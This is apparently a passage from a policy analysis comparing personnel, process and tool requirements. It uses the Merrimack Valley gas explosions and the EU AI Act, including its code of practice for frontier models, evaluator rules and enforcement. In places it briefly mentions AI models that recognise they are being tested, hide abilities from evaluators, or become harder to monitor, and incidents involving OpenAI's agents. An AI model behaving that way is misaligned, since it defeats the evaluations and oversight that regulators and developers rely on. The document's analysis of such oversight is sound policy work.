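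Scores also depend on the setup, meaning the software around the model. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent instead of 100, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent. If the legal threshold were 85 per cent, the setup would determine whether the OpenAI model was above or below it. A law would have to specify which setup counts, and developers would argue for the one that suited them. For a test of dangerous abilities, the safest choice would usually be the setup in which the model performs best, because a determined criminal would look for it too.

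ARC-AGI-3 measures general problem-solving, not danger, but safety tests can go out of date in similar ways. Once every new model can complete all the tasks in a hacking test, the test can no longer show which is the most dangerous. A fixed list of harmful requests has a similar problem, because when every model refuses all of them, the results show little about how the models would respond to other requests.

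### Secret tests, renewal and monitoring

Secret tests, like the NSA's benchmark, make it harder for developers to train on the questions but do nothing about evaluation awareness. Secrecy also keeps outside researchers from checking the questions for mistakes, the way they checked New York's published audits. A government could partly fix this by publishing old questions when it replaces them.

Regular updates fix tests that have become too easy. The June order allows for them because it names the officials who maintain the benchmark and set the threshold but doesn't name the benchmark itself, so they can make the test harder without a new order. A law could do the same by requiring developers to give a public body access to each new model and letting that body choose the tests. The law would then depend less on any particular evaluation suite and more on the evaluators' skill and independence,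 so it would matter more who is allowed to be an evaluator.

Monitoring after release avoids the problem of artificial tests because monitors observe the model's real work. It can also find failures too rare for any practical test. If a model gives dangerous help in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 1 per cent chance of catching it. A service that handles 10 million conversations a day would produce about 100 examples daily. But some of those 100 people may already have used the help, and monitors can find these conversations only by examining private exchanges or having another AI system do so. Developers of downloadable models would not see conversations that people run on their own computers, so testing before release may be their only chance to find the problem while they can still act on it.

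## The Merrimack Valley gas explosions: three remedies for one accident

On 13 September 2018, gas fires and explosions broke out across Lawrence, Andover and North Andover, in the Merrimack Valley in Massachusetts. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced them to one step missing from a construction plan. It recommended changes to who approves such plans (a personnel requirement), how gas companies prepare them (several process requirements) and what equipment protects customers (a tool requirement). We can therefore compare all three kinds of requirement against the same failure.

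### How high-pressure gas reached the houses

Columbia Gas of Massachusetts, a subsidiary of NiSource, supplied the area partly through cast-iron mains dating from the early 1900s. Fourteen regulator stations cut the gas pressure from about 75 pounds per square inch (psi) to about 0.5 psi, low enough for a stove to use directly. Houses on a low-pressure system like this one rely on the station to control the pressure because they don't have the individual regulators used in high-pressure systems.

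A regulator is a valve that opens when the pressure downstream falls and closes when that pressure rises. It measures the pressure through a small pipe called a sensing line. Each station had two regulators in a row, so the second could take over if the first failed. At the Winthrop Avenue station in Lawrence, the sensing lines for both ran to the same cast-iron main.

NTSB's *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019) sets out what happened next:

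1. In late 2016, Columbia Gas finished laying a plastic main to replace the cast-iron one, and connected the two. The sensing lines stayed on the old main, which did no harm while both mains had the same pressure.
2. City restrictions on digging up the streets delayed the project for more than a year. Work resumed in 2018.
3. Shortly before 4 p.m. on 13 September, a crew about half a mile from the station closed the valves on a pipe linking the two mains and cut it.
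4. The pressure in the old main began to fall. The regulators opened to raise it, but their gas now went only into the plastic main, so the reading kept falling and they opened fully.
5. High-pressure gas flowed into homes, where pilot lights and burners flared up and started fires.

The company's control room in Ohio received a high-pressure alarm at 4:04 p.m. but could not close any valves remotely. A technician reduced the flow at Winthrop Avenue at about 4:30.

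Leonel Rondon, who was 18, died when a house exploded and its chimney fell on the car he was sitting in. At least 29 other people were injured. The accident damaged 131 buildings, and officials asked more than 50,000 people to leave their homes. The crew had followed its instructions. The gas pressure regulators, like MCAS on the 737 MAX, worked as designed but acted on a misleading reading.

### Why the plan left out the sensing lines

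The engineer who wrote the plan had an engineering degree and about a year's experience when he joined the project. He relied mainly on the company's digital maps, which did not show sensing lines. The department that maintained the regulators knew more about the sensing lines, but its signature on the project reviews was optional and nobody got it.

Other employees knew that the lines had to move. In October 2016, a construction leader said so in an email to the regulator department. He signed project reviews before and after that email, but never objected that the plan had no instruction to move the lines. The email's recipient later left the company, and almost all the project's staff changed during the delay. The engineer also said he had discussed sensing lines with the regulator department and thought afterward that he needed to do nothing more.

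After a crew in Kentucky narrowly missed a sensing line in 2014, NiSource warned its staff that cutting a regulator off from its sensing line could cause a catastrophe. But it required them to consult the regulator department only when digging within 25 feet of a station, so the rule didn't cover the crew in Lawrence, which was more than 2,000 feet away.

### What the NTSB recommended

The NTSB made its first recommendations two months after the accident, in *Natural Gas Distribution System Project Development and Review* (2018), and added more in its final report.

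| Remedy | Kind of requirement | What it might have done in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| A licensed engineer's seal on gas plans | Personnel | Caught the omission, if the engineer asked about sensing lines |
| Review by every affected department | Process | Caught the omission |
| Complete and accessible records | Process | Prevented the omission |
| Management of change | Process | Revealed the danger before work began |
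| Staff watching the pressure, ready to close valves | Process | Shortened the release of gas |
| Protection that no single error can defeat | Tool | Kept high-pressure gas out of homes despite the error |

Management of change is a procedure in which a company identifies and controls the hazards of a change before making it. Columbia Gas used checklists instead. None of its project forms mentioned sensing lines, so an engineer could complete every form without thinking about the lines.

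The NTSB also discussed safety management systems, the company-wide procedures that aircraft makers must now adopt. It had asked for a pipeline standard in 2012, after an oil spill in Michigan, and the American Petroleum Institute published one in 2015. NiSource started with its Virginia subsidiary and had not yet introduced the system in Massachusetts when the accident happened, so the accident is not evidence that such systems fail. The Kentucky near miss shows that a company can report and investigate a hazard and still write too narrow a precaution.

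### Preventing the error or limiting the harm

Better records would have taken effect earliest. If the maps had shown the sensing lines running to the old main, the engineer would probably have noticed them when he planned to abandon it. Even with poor maps, a reviewer from the regulator department might have noticed the problem, since the two regulator technicians in the Lawrence area had more than 45 years of experience between them.

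Both remedies still depend on someone realizing that the sensing lines matter to the job. The engineer had received training on regulators and sensing lines, and the construction leader knew about these particular lines. The NTSB was more confident about a formal risk assessment, in which engineers work through how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. It concluded that this would have identified the error. That is plausible, because what happens if the sensing lines lose pressure is an obvious question to ask in such an assessment, though the NTSB had the benefit of hindsight.

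A technician at the station could not have prevented the pressure from rising but could have closed the valves much sooner. The NTSB's first report stated that Columbia Gas had required a technician to monitor such work until about four years earlier. NiSource denied ever having this policy, and the NTSB later found no documents showing that the policy had existed.

The equipment remedy is the only one that would still have worked if everyone had overlooked the sensing lines. Two regulators are much safer than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail that year is 1 in a million. If there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that someone cuts off the pipe they both measure, the total risk is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher. Engineers call it a common mode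 failure when a single cause disables both regulators.

A relief valve on the plastic main would have released gas into the open air as the pressure there rose. An automatic shut-off valve would have helped only if it measured the pressure in the plastic main. If it had measured the pressure in the old main instead, it would have detected a fall, as the regulators did, and stayed open.

The Winthrop Avenue station met the federal rules, which already said that no single incident should disable both a regulator and its backup. But the rules' only examples of such an incident were an explosion in the station and damage by a vehicle. The NTSB had seen this failure before, in El Paso in 1977, when a gas company isolated a section of cast-iron main that had sensing lines attached and the regulators sent high-pressure gas to more than 750 customers. Nobody died. The NTSB listed six other accidents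 since 1969 in which high-pressure gas had entered a low-pressure system, through mistaken connections, damaged equipment or errors during maintenance.

### How much depended on the licence

In its first report, the NTSB wrote that a review by all departments, "along with the seal of approval from a professional engineer", would probably have found the omission. That could be true even if one of these remedies added little to the other. Suppose the full review had an 80 per cent chance of finding the omission and the licensed engineer had an independent 30 per cent chance. Together they would have had an 86 per cent chance (1 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86), only 6 percentage points more than the review alone.

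Two licensed engineers had signed off on the project, but neither found the omission. One supervised the engineer who wrote the plan, and he told investigators that he did not look at every step of every project. The other, the director of field engineering, said he reviewed projects at a high level.

Supporters of licensing can reply that neither man was in responsible charge. The exemption for utilities meant that nobody had to seal the plans, so neither had to answer personally for their completeness. Having to seal them might have made the supervisor read more carefully, or ask the regulator department to check them, and then licensing would have led to the better review. But he would have worked from the same maps, and the NTSB does not explain how he would have learned where the sensing lines were without that department's help.

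Columbia Gas might have achieved much of this with a simpler rule that made a named senior engineer, licensed or not, responsible for checking every step. A licence might matter more if managers pressed the engineer to approve a bad plan, but the NTSB did not report any such pressure here.

The final report made a weaker claim about the licence. It formally found only that a seal would "illustrate" that a qualified professional had approved the plans, and it gave the probable cause as weak engineering management. It still recommended that 34 states end their exemptions for gas projects.

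The engineering society NSPE spent several weeks discussing licensing and its exemptions with NTSB staff, according to *Emergency Response*, an article in its magazine (Boykin, 2019). NCEES's *NTSB report on gas explosion emphasizes role of engineering licensure* also endorsed the recommendation. Both organizations have an interest in wider licensing, and neither compared accidents in states with and without the exemption.

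### What Massachusetts and other states did

Massachusetts enacted a law within seven weeks of the first recommendations. Signed on 31 December 2018 and effective immediately, it requires a licensed engineer's seal on plans for gas work that could pose a material risk to public safety. The law is narrower than the NTSB's recommendation, which covered all public utilities.

The next day, NiSource began requiring seals on complex projects in all its subsidiaries. It counts a project as complex if it needs a temporary bypass or has more than two connections to a main, so the rule would probably have covered the South Union Street work. The company also made reviews by other departments compulsory, mapped the sensing lines on its low-pressure systems and began installing automatic pressure controls on those systems. It replaced the low-pressure network in the area of the accident with a high-pressure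 one, which has a regulator at each house.

The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. In letters sent in October 2019, it asked governors to reply within 90 days (NTSB, 2019). New York already had a bill to remove its exemption. Vermont had no such exemption according to the NTSB's table, but a state agency there had asked the utility regulator to consider the earlier recommendations. The exemptions are hard to count. The letters referred to 31 states, a figure the NTSB later corrected to 34, whereas Boykin counted 16 that exempt public utilities.

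### The federal law and the unfinished rules

Massachusetts' members of Congress wrote a bill named after Leonel Rondon. It would have required a licensed engineer to approve certain gas work across the country, according to *Battling for Pipeline Safety* (Hamilton, 2019). Congress passed a weaker version in the PIPES Act of 2020, which requires "relevant qualified personnel" to certify construction plans. They can be a licensed engineer, a "subject matter expert" or another employee with the necessary knowledge and skills.

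The act left the detailed rules to the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), the federal pipeline regulator. In its proposed rule, *Pipeline Safety* (2023), PHMSA accepted that a licensed engineer might give the best assurance of a good review. But it was unsure that every state had enough licensed engineers, and worried that a shortage could delay urgent repairs. It suggested that companies use them for the riskiest projects if they could find them, and left states free to require more.

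The two licensed engineers who approved the South Union Street project could therefore have certified it under the proposed federal rule, but the rule would have required them to certify that the plan was accurate and complete, as part of a compulsory management-of-change process.

The rest of the proposal follows the NTSB's process and equipment remedies fairly closely. Companies would have to keep complete records of their pressure controls and post a qualified person at the regulator station during risky construction, unless the station already had remote monitoring and remote or automatic shut-off. New or altered stations on low-pressure systems would need at least two methods of protection, and companies would have to reduce the risk that one event could disable both. For safety management systems, the act asked only for a report on how many gas companies had adopted one, according to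 PHMSA (2021).

PHMSA expected the whole proposal to cost about $110 million a year and estimated that the 2018 accident cost about $1.7 billion. Ignoring any other benefits, the rule would pay for itself if it prevented one accident of that size roughly every 15 years (1,700 ÷ 110 = 15.5). Most previous accidents of this kind were much smaller. The equipment standards for regulator stations would cost only $1.2 million a year, compared with $34.8 million for the people watching the pressure. One reason is that the design standard applies only to new or modified stations. Companies could choose other ways to reduce the risk at older stations.

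These rules were still not in force in early December 2026, more than eight years after the accident. Congress had given PHMSA one year to issue the rules on upgrading regulator stations, according to The PIOGA Press. An advisory committee considered the proposal on 28 May 2026. It supported all the main parts but attached conditions to many of them, according to *The Distribution Rule Advances* (Speicher, 2026). PHMSA was also considering whether to let companies use the same method of protection twice. That would be risky if both devices measured the same pipe, as they did at Winthrop Avenue, so the final rule would need to keep the provision on single events.

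PHMSA's *PIPES Act 2020 Web Chart* (2026) lists 14 December 2026 as the planned publication date for the rule. ITS (2026), a training company, reports that an official at a gas industry association expected publication between April and June 2027, with the hardest parts taking effect around January 2028.

### Whether the changes have reduced accidents

Nobody appears to have measured whether the Massachusetts law has made gas work safer. Like building collapses, accidents on this scale are so rare that a few years without one don't prove much. NiSource also changed its reviews, records and equipment around the time it introduced the seal, so its safety record can't show which change helped.

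Smaller failures would be more informative. In the 15 years before the accident, NiSource's network had four other cases of excess pressure and one near miss, or about one event every three years. The United States has roughly 1,500 gas distribution companies. If they all reported such events the same way, researchers could compare states that require a seal with states that don't, before and after each law.

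Gas companies could learn something sooner by recording each serious omission found in their plan reviews, who found it and whether that person had a licence. To test the effect of the licence separately, a company could give licensed engineers and experienced regulator technicians the same old plans, some with a known omission, and count how many omissions each group found.

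## The EU AI Act: people, process and tools in one law

The European Union's AI Act combines personnel, process and tool requirements for AI in a single law. It entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. In July 2026 the EU softened some duties and postponed others through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

Most of the duties discussed here concern two groups of products. The first is high-risk AI systems, whose faults could seriously harm people's safety or rights, such as software that ranks job applicants or emergency patients. The company that develops and sells such a system is its provider, and the organisation that uses it is its deployer. For the triage model, the provider is the software company and the deployer is the hospital. The second group is general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk for any model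 trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

| Kind of requirement | Article | Who must comply | What they must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 4 | All providers and deployers | Support their staff's AI literacy | February 2025, weakened in July 2026 |
| Personnel | 14 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Make oversight possible and assign competent people to it | December 2027 or August 2028 |
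| Process | 9 and 17 | Providers of high-risk systems | Manage risks and quality | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Tool | 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Evaluate models with "standardised protocols and tools" | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |

### AI literacy and human overseers

Article 4 originally required companies to do their best to ensure that staff working with AI had "a sufficient level of AI literacy", meaning enough knowledge to use it sensibly and recognise its risks. Since 27 July 2026 companies only have to "support the development of AI literacy" and need not guarantee any individual's level. The EU made the change to reduce the burden on companies, especially small ones. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission had proposed removing the duty on companies altogether, but the European Parliament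 insisted on keeping a softer version.

A hospital could probably comply now by offering its nurses a suitable online course on the triage model, even if half of them learned little from it. An inspector can easily confirm that the course exists, much as California's inspectors confirmed that employers had a written safety programme.

The rules on human oversight are more demanding. In the European Commission's online text of the amended Act, *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can monitor them, override their output and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which uses the July 2026 text,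 confirms that the Omnibus did not change that wording.

These articles don't require a degree, exam or registration, so the hospital decides who is competent. They do require overseers to have authority, which a qualification can't give them. A nurse who can move a patient up the queue without asking anyone is a more useful overseer than an engineer who has to file a request. But a practitioner writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, says companies often assume an organisational chart proves they have proper oversight.

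*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. That seems right for an emergency department, where a nurse who understands automation bias may still accept the model's ranking when 40 patients are waiting.

The strictest rule concerns software that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The second check adds limited protection because both people are looking at the same blurry photograph and will often make the same mistake, like the two gas regulators in Lawrence that measured the same main. National or EU law can waive the second check for police and border authorities on the grounds that the check is disproportionate, although a false match in their work could lead to an arrest.

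### Risk management and quality management

*Article 9* requires providers of high-risk systems to repeat a cycle of steps for as long as the system is in use. They must identify foreseeable risks, estimate how serious they are under normal use and foreseeable misuse, add any that appear after sale, and take measures against them. They must also test the system before selling it, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds".

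Setting the threshold beforehand stops the triage model's maker from lowering it after a disappointing result, but the maker still chooses the threshold. If hospitals using the model see 10,000 true emergencies a year, a 98 per cent threshold allows it to misrank 200 of them, and a 90 per cent threshold allows 1,000. The Act requires the threshold to be "appropriate" and the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable", but gives no number for either.

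*Article 17* requires a written quality management system with at least 13 elements, including design checks, data handling, testing, incident reporting and record-keeping. One element is an "accountability framework" that sets out what managers and other staff are responsible for. This framework resembles responsible charge without the licence, and could make it harder for everyone on a project to assume that somebody else had done a safety check, as happened with the sensing lines at Columbia Gas. Small companies can have simpler systems if their products still meet the Act's level of protection.

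Most providers of systems for the high-risk uses listed in the Act will assess their own compliance. Outside assessors mainly assess biometric systems and products that already need an outside assessment under other EU laws, such as many medical devices.

### How standards make the duties checkable

An inspector can't easily enforce a word like "appropriate", so the EU usually has its standards organisations, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, write harmonised standards that fill in the details. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume it has met the legal duties the standard covers unless they find evidence otherwise.

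Article 17 requires test procedures "before, during and after" development. A standard could turn this into a dated test plan, a pass mark, the approver's name, and a record of every failure and repair. An inspector could then ask for each item. DO-178C does the same for aircraft software, with up to 71 objectives. Such a standard can make a company's work easier to check, but a company with a complete file can still have chosen the wrong test, as Boeing did when it left the sensor fault out of its simulations.

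prEN 18286, on quality management, was the first draft standard for the Act to reach public consultation. The consultation began in late 2025, after the Commission's original deadline for the whole set of standards. According to the law firm CMS, an annex to the draft matches its requirements to the Act's.

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules largely because the standards were late and many countries had not set up enforcement authorities. Rules for the uses listed in the Act, which include emergency triage, moved from August 2026 to December 2027. Rules for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws moved to August 2028. A triage model that also counts as a medical device may belong to both groups.

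Waiting for the standards has a reasonable purpose, since companies would otherwise have paid lawyers to guess what the Act required and might have had to redo the work. But the delay also gives companies more time to sell systems that will escape most of the rules. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the deadline can generally keep selling that model without complying until it significantly changes the design. A company selling the triage model in November 2027 would therefore have reason to put off improvements. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must eventually comply even without a redesign.

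### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Companies can already be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, published in 2023. It requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct problems. An outside certifier checks the management system and returns for regular audits. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had been certified.

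Much of that work should help a company prepare for Article 17. But ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the Act, so the certificate brings no presumption of conformity. The certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, not whether a particular product is safe. The triage model's maker could hold one even if the model misranked a tenth of emergencies, as long as the company had followed its own procedures for assessing the model. The company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, so a buyer should check that it applies to the product on offer.

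No good study seems to have tested whether certified AI companies cause less harm. ISO 9001, the equivalent standard for quality management, is a discouraging precedent because certification seemed to do little to reduce injuries in California.

### The code of practice for the most capable models

*Article 55*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Act names no protocol or tool, although its wording resembles a tool requirement. China's standard specifies the number of questions and the pass mark, while the EU relies on a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025.

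Providers can use the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard appears. The code does not give them a presumption of conformity, as stated in the Omnibus regulation, so the Commission can still decide that a signatory has broken the law. A provider that doesn't sign must show that it complies in another adequate way.

*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the chapter for models with systemic risk, works roughly as follows:

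1. **Framework.** The developer writes down how it will assess and reduce severe risks, and who is responsible. It sends this framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and reviews it at least once a year. It also sets points during development at which it will run lighter evaluations.
2. **Risk identification.** The developer must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others.
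3. **Evaluation.** For each risk, the developer tests the model, works out how it could lead to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Testers must try to draw out the model's full abilities, including any it might hide.
4. **Acceptance decision.** The developer compares the result with risk levels that it defined in advance, allowing a margin for error. If the risk is unacceptable, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back.
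5. **Report.** The developer sends the AI Office a model report explaining its tests and its decision, normally before release. The office doesn't have to approve the model, so the developer can release it without waiting for a reply.
6. **Incident reporting.** The developer has between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, has a limit of 5 days.

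These steps are more specific than those in California's SB 53 but have the same central weakness, because the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. Suppose two developers find that their models could teach a biology student to make a dangerous virus in six months instead of two years. One could define that as unacceptable and hold its model back, while the other could set its limit at one month and release its model. The AI Office could challenge the second developer's limit, but it would have to argue that the limit was unreasonable without an agreed figure to compare it with.

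### Who may evaluate a model

The code also includes a personnel requirement with stated qualifications, which is rare in frontier AI. Evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk. Examples of qualifications in the code include a doctorate or equivalent experience in the relevant field, developing a widely used evaluation method, and three years of relevant practical work. A team testing whether a model can help make a virus would need someone who knows virology as well as people who know how to test language models.

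Evaluators also need enough time and access to use that expertise. The code suggests that at least 20 working days is adequate for most evaluations. Developers must provide enough computing power and engineering help. Where appropriate, they must also provide a version of the model with few safeguards, so that evaluators can measure what the model could do if a criminal removed its safeguards. An expert with three days on the public chatbot may learn less than a competent generalist with a month on that version.

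Developers must normally use independent outside evaluators as well as their own staff. These evaluators need experience and knowledge of the risk, proper information security, and a willingness to protect commercial secrets. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator.

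Both exemptions are understandable, because repeating every test for a minor update would waste experts' time and few people can test a model for biological risks. But models are judged similarly safe partly on their benchmark scores, which can mislead if the models recognise that they are being tested. A developer also has less reason to search hard for an evaluator if failing to find one removes the duty, although it is expected under the code to start looking early and advertise.

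Unlike a licence, the qualifications involve no exam, and nobody can strike a careless evaluator off a register. The developer also still chooses the evaluator. But the rule addresses METR's problem at OpenAI, where access depended on the company's goodwill. A signatory that gave its outside evaluators two days and a heavily restricted model would have to explain this to the AI Office.

### Who signed the code

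The European Commission published its first list of signatories to the code in August 2025. It included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

Article 55 applies to companies whether or not they sign the code of practice, so Meta must still evaluate its most capable models. It can use a method other than the code's, but it has to persuade the Commission that the method is adequate.

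Several signatories had already published safety frameworks and used outside testers, so signing may have changed little for them, just as mandatory electronic logs changed little for the largest trucking companies.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on new general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it can evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, whereas the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

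The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative and thinks it now expects companies to have their documents ready. The office also opened channels for whistleblowers, for complaints from the public and for companies that build on other developers' models.

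On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that providers should "get their house in order" and that the EU could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents. The spokesman also said that the Act was "fully enforced", which was an exaggeration, since the high-risk rules were more than a year away.

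In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details. According to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The only steps made public by then were requests for information, and no fine or recall had been announced.

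### Does the Act cover the attack on Hugging Face?

Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The code seems to require a report within five days of the developer learning that its model was involved in a serious cyberattack. This requirement fits the attack much better than SB 53's definition of an incident does.

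OpenAI could object that the attack involved unreleased models, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The Commission could reply that Article 55 explicitly includes risks from a model's development, and that the code OpenAI signed calls for safety work throughout a model's life. The Commission also gained its power to fine only after the attack. A similar attack in 2027 would be a clearer test of the Act, but the argument about unreleased models would remain unless the Commission or a court settled it first.

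### Has anyone changed how they work?

Companies mostly cite procedures when they describe their compliance. In a post about labelling AI-generated content, OpenAI listed pre-release tests, public reports on its models, a network of outside red-teamers and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI had all of these before the Commission gained its powers, so they are not evidence that the Act changed anything.

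The changes OpenAI made after the attack on Hugging Face are as hard to attribute to the Act as to SB 53, because the company was under pressure from several sources at once. OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers to the Commission's questions could provide better evidence, especially if they include dates and internal records, but the Commission has not published them.

The model reports might also show changes, but developers send them to the AI Office and do not have to publish them in full. Researchers could still use what developers disclose about each new model to record how many days outside evaluators had, whether they tested a version without safeguards, and whether the developer delayed the release because of what they found. Researchers could then compare models released before and after August 2026, and signatories with Meta. With so few companies the result would be rough, but if the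 evaluators' time increased from 5 days to 20 at most signatories and did not increase at Meta, that would suggest the code mattered.

### Too burdensome or too weak

Companies criticised the evaluator rules while the code was still a draft. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objected that giving outside evaluators so much time, computing power and access went "far beyond" existing practice. It also called for removing a requirement to report every six months, arguing that the reports would divert safety researchers into redundant paperwork. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2504080025*, another submission in the register, said outside assessment before release should be encouraged only when the model posed additional risks and the developer lacked its own expertise but could find a qualified assessor.

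The complaint about paperwork has some merit, because the AI Office learns little from a report on an unchanged model. The final code still includes updates every six months on a developer's most capable models, with exceptions for cases such as an unchanged model. The objection that the evaluator rules exceeded existing practice is weaker, because the rules were meant to change a practice that let developers decide how much their critics could see. Requiring outside assessment only when a developer lacks expertise would also miss its main purpose, since the most expert developers can have the strongest commercial reasons to release.

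The EU accepted part of the industry's case when it postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Complying without the standards would have been hardest for a small company like the triage model's maker, which has far less money for lawyers than OpenAI.

Other critics think the Act is too weak where the danger is greatest. In November, three non-profit groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders to ask for full enforcement against frontier developers. According to Uuk's summary, they argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to check claims about evaluation results and the computing power used in training. They wanted the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the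 market.

Checking every model would take many more people. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If developers release 50 covered models or major updates a year, and two officials spend the code's 20 working days testing each one for each of the four named risks, the work would take 8,000 working days (50 × 4 × 2 × 20). That is slightly more than 36 people can work in a year at 220 days each (36 × 220 = 7,920), so the unit would have no time left to read model reports or investigate an incident. It could instead repeat a few of each developer's tests without warning, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution readings, and developers would then have to be careful with all of them.

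National authorities have a similar problem with high-risk systems. By March 2026, only eight of the EU's 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their single contact point for enforcement, though the deadline was August 2025. The postponement gives the others until December 2027 to find inspectors who can judge whether a risk assessment is sound and not just well written.
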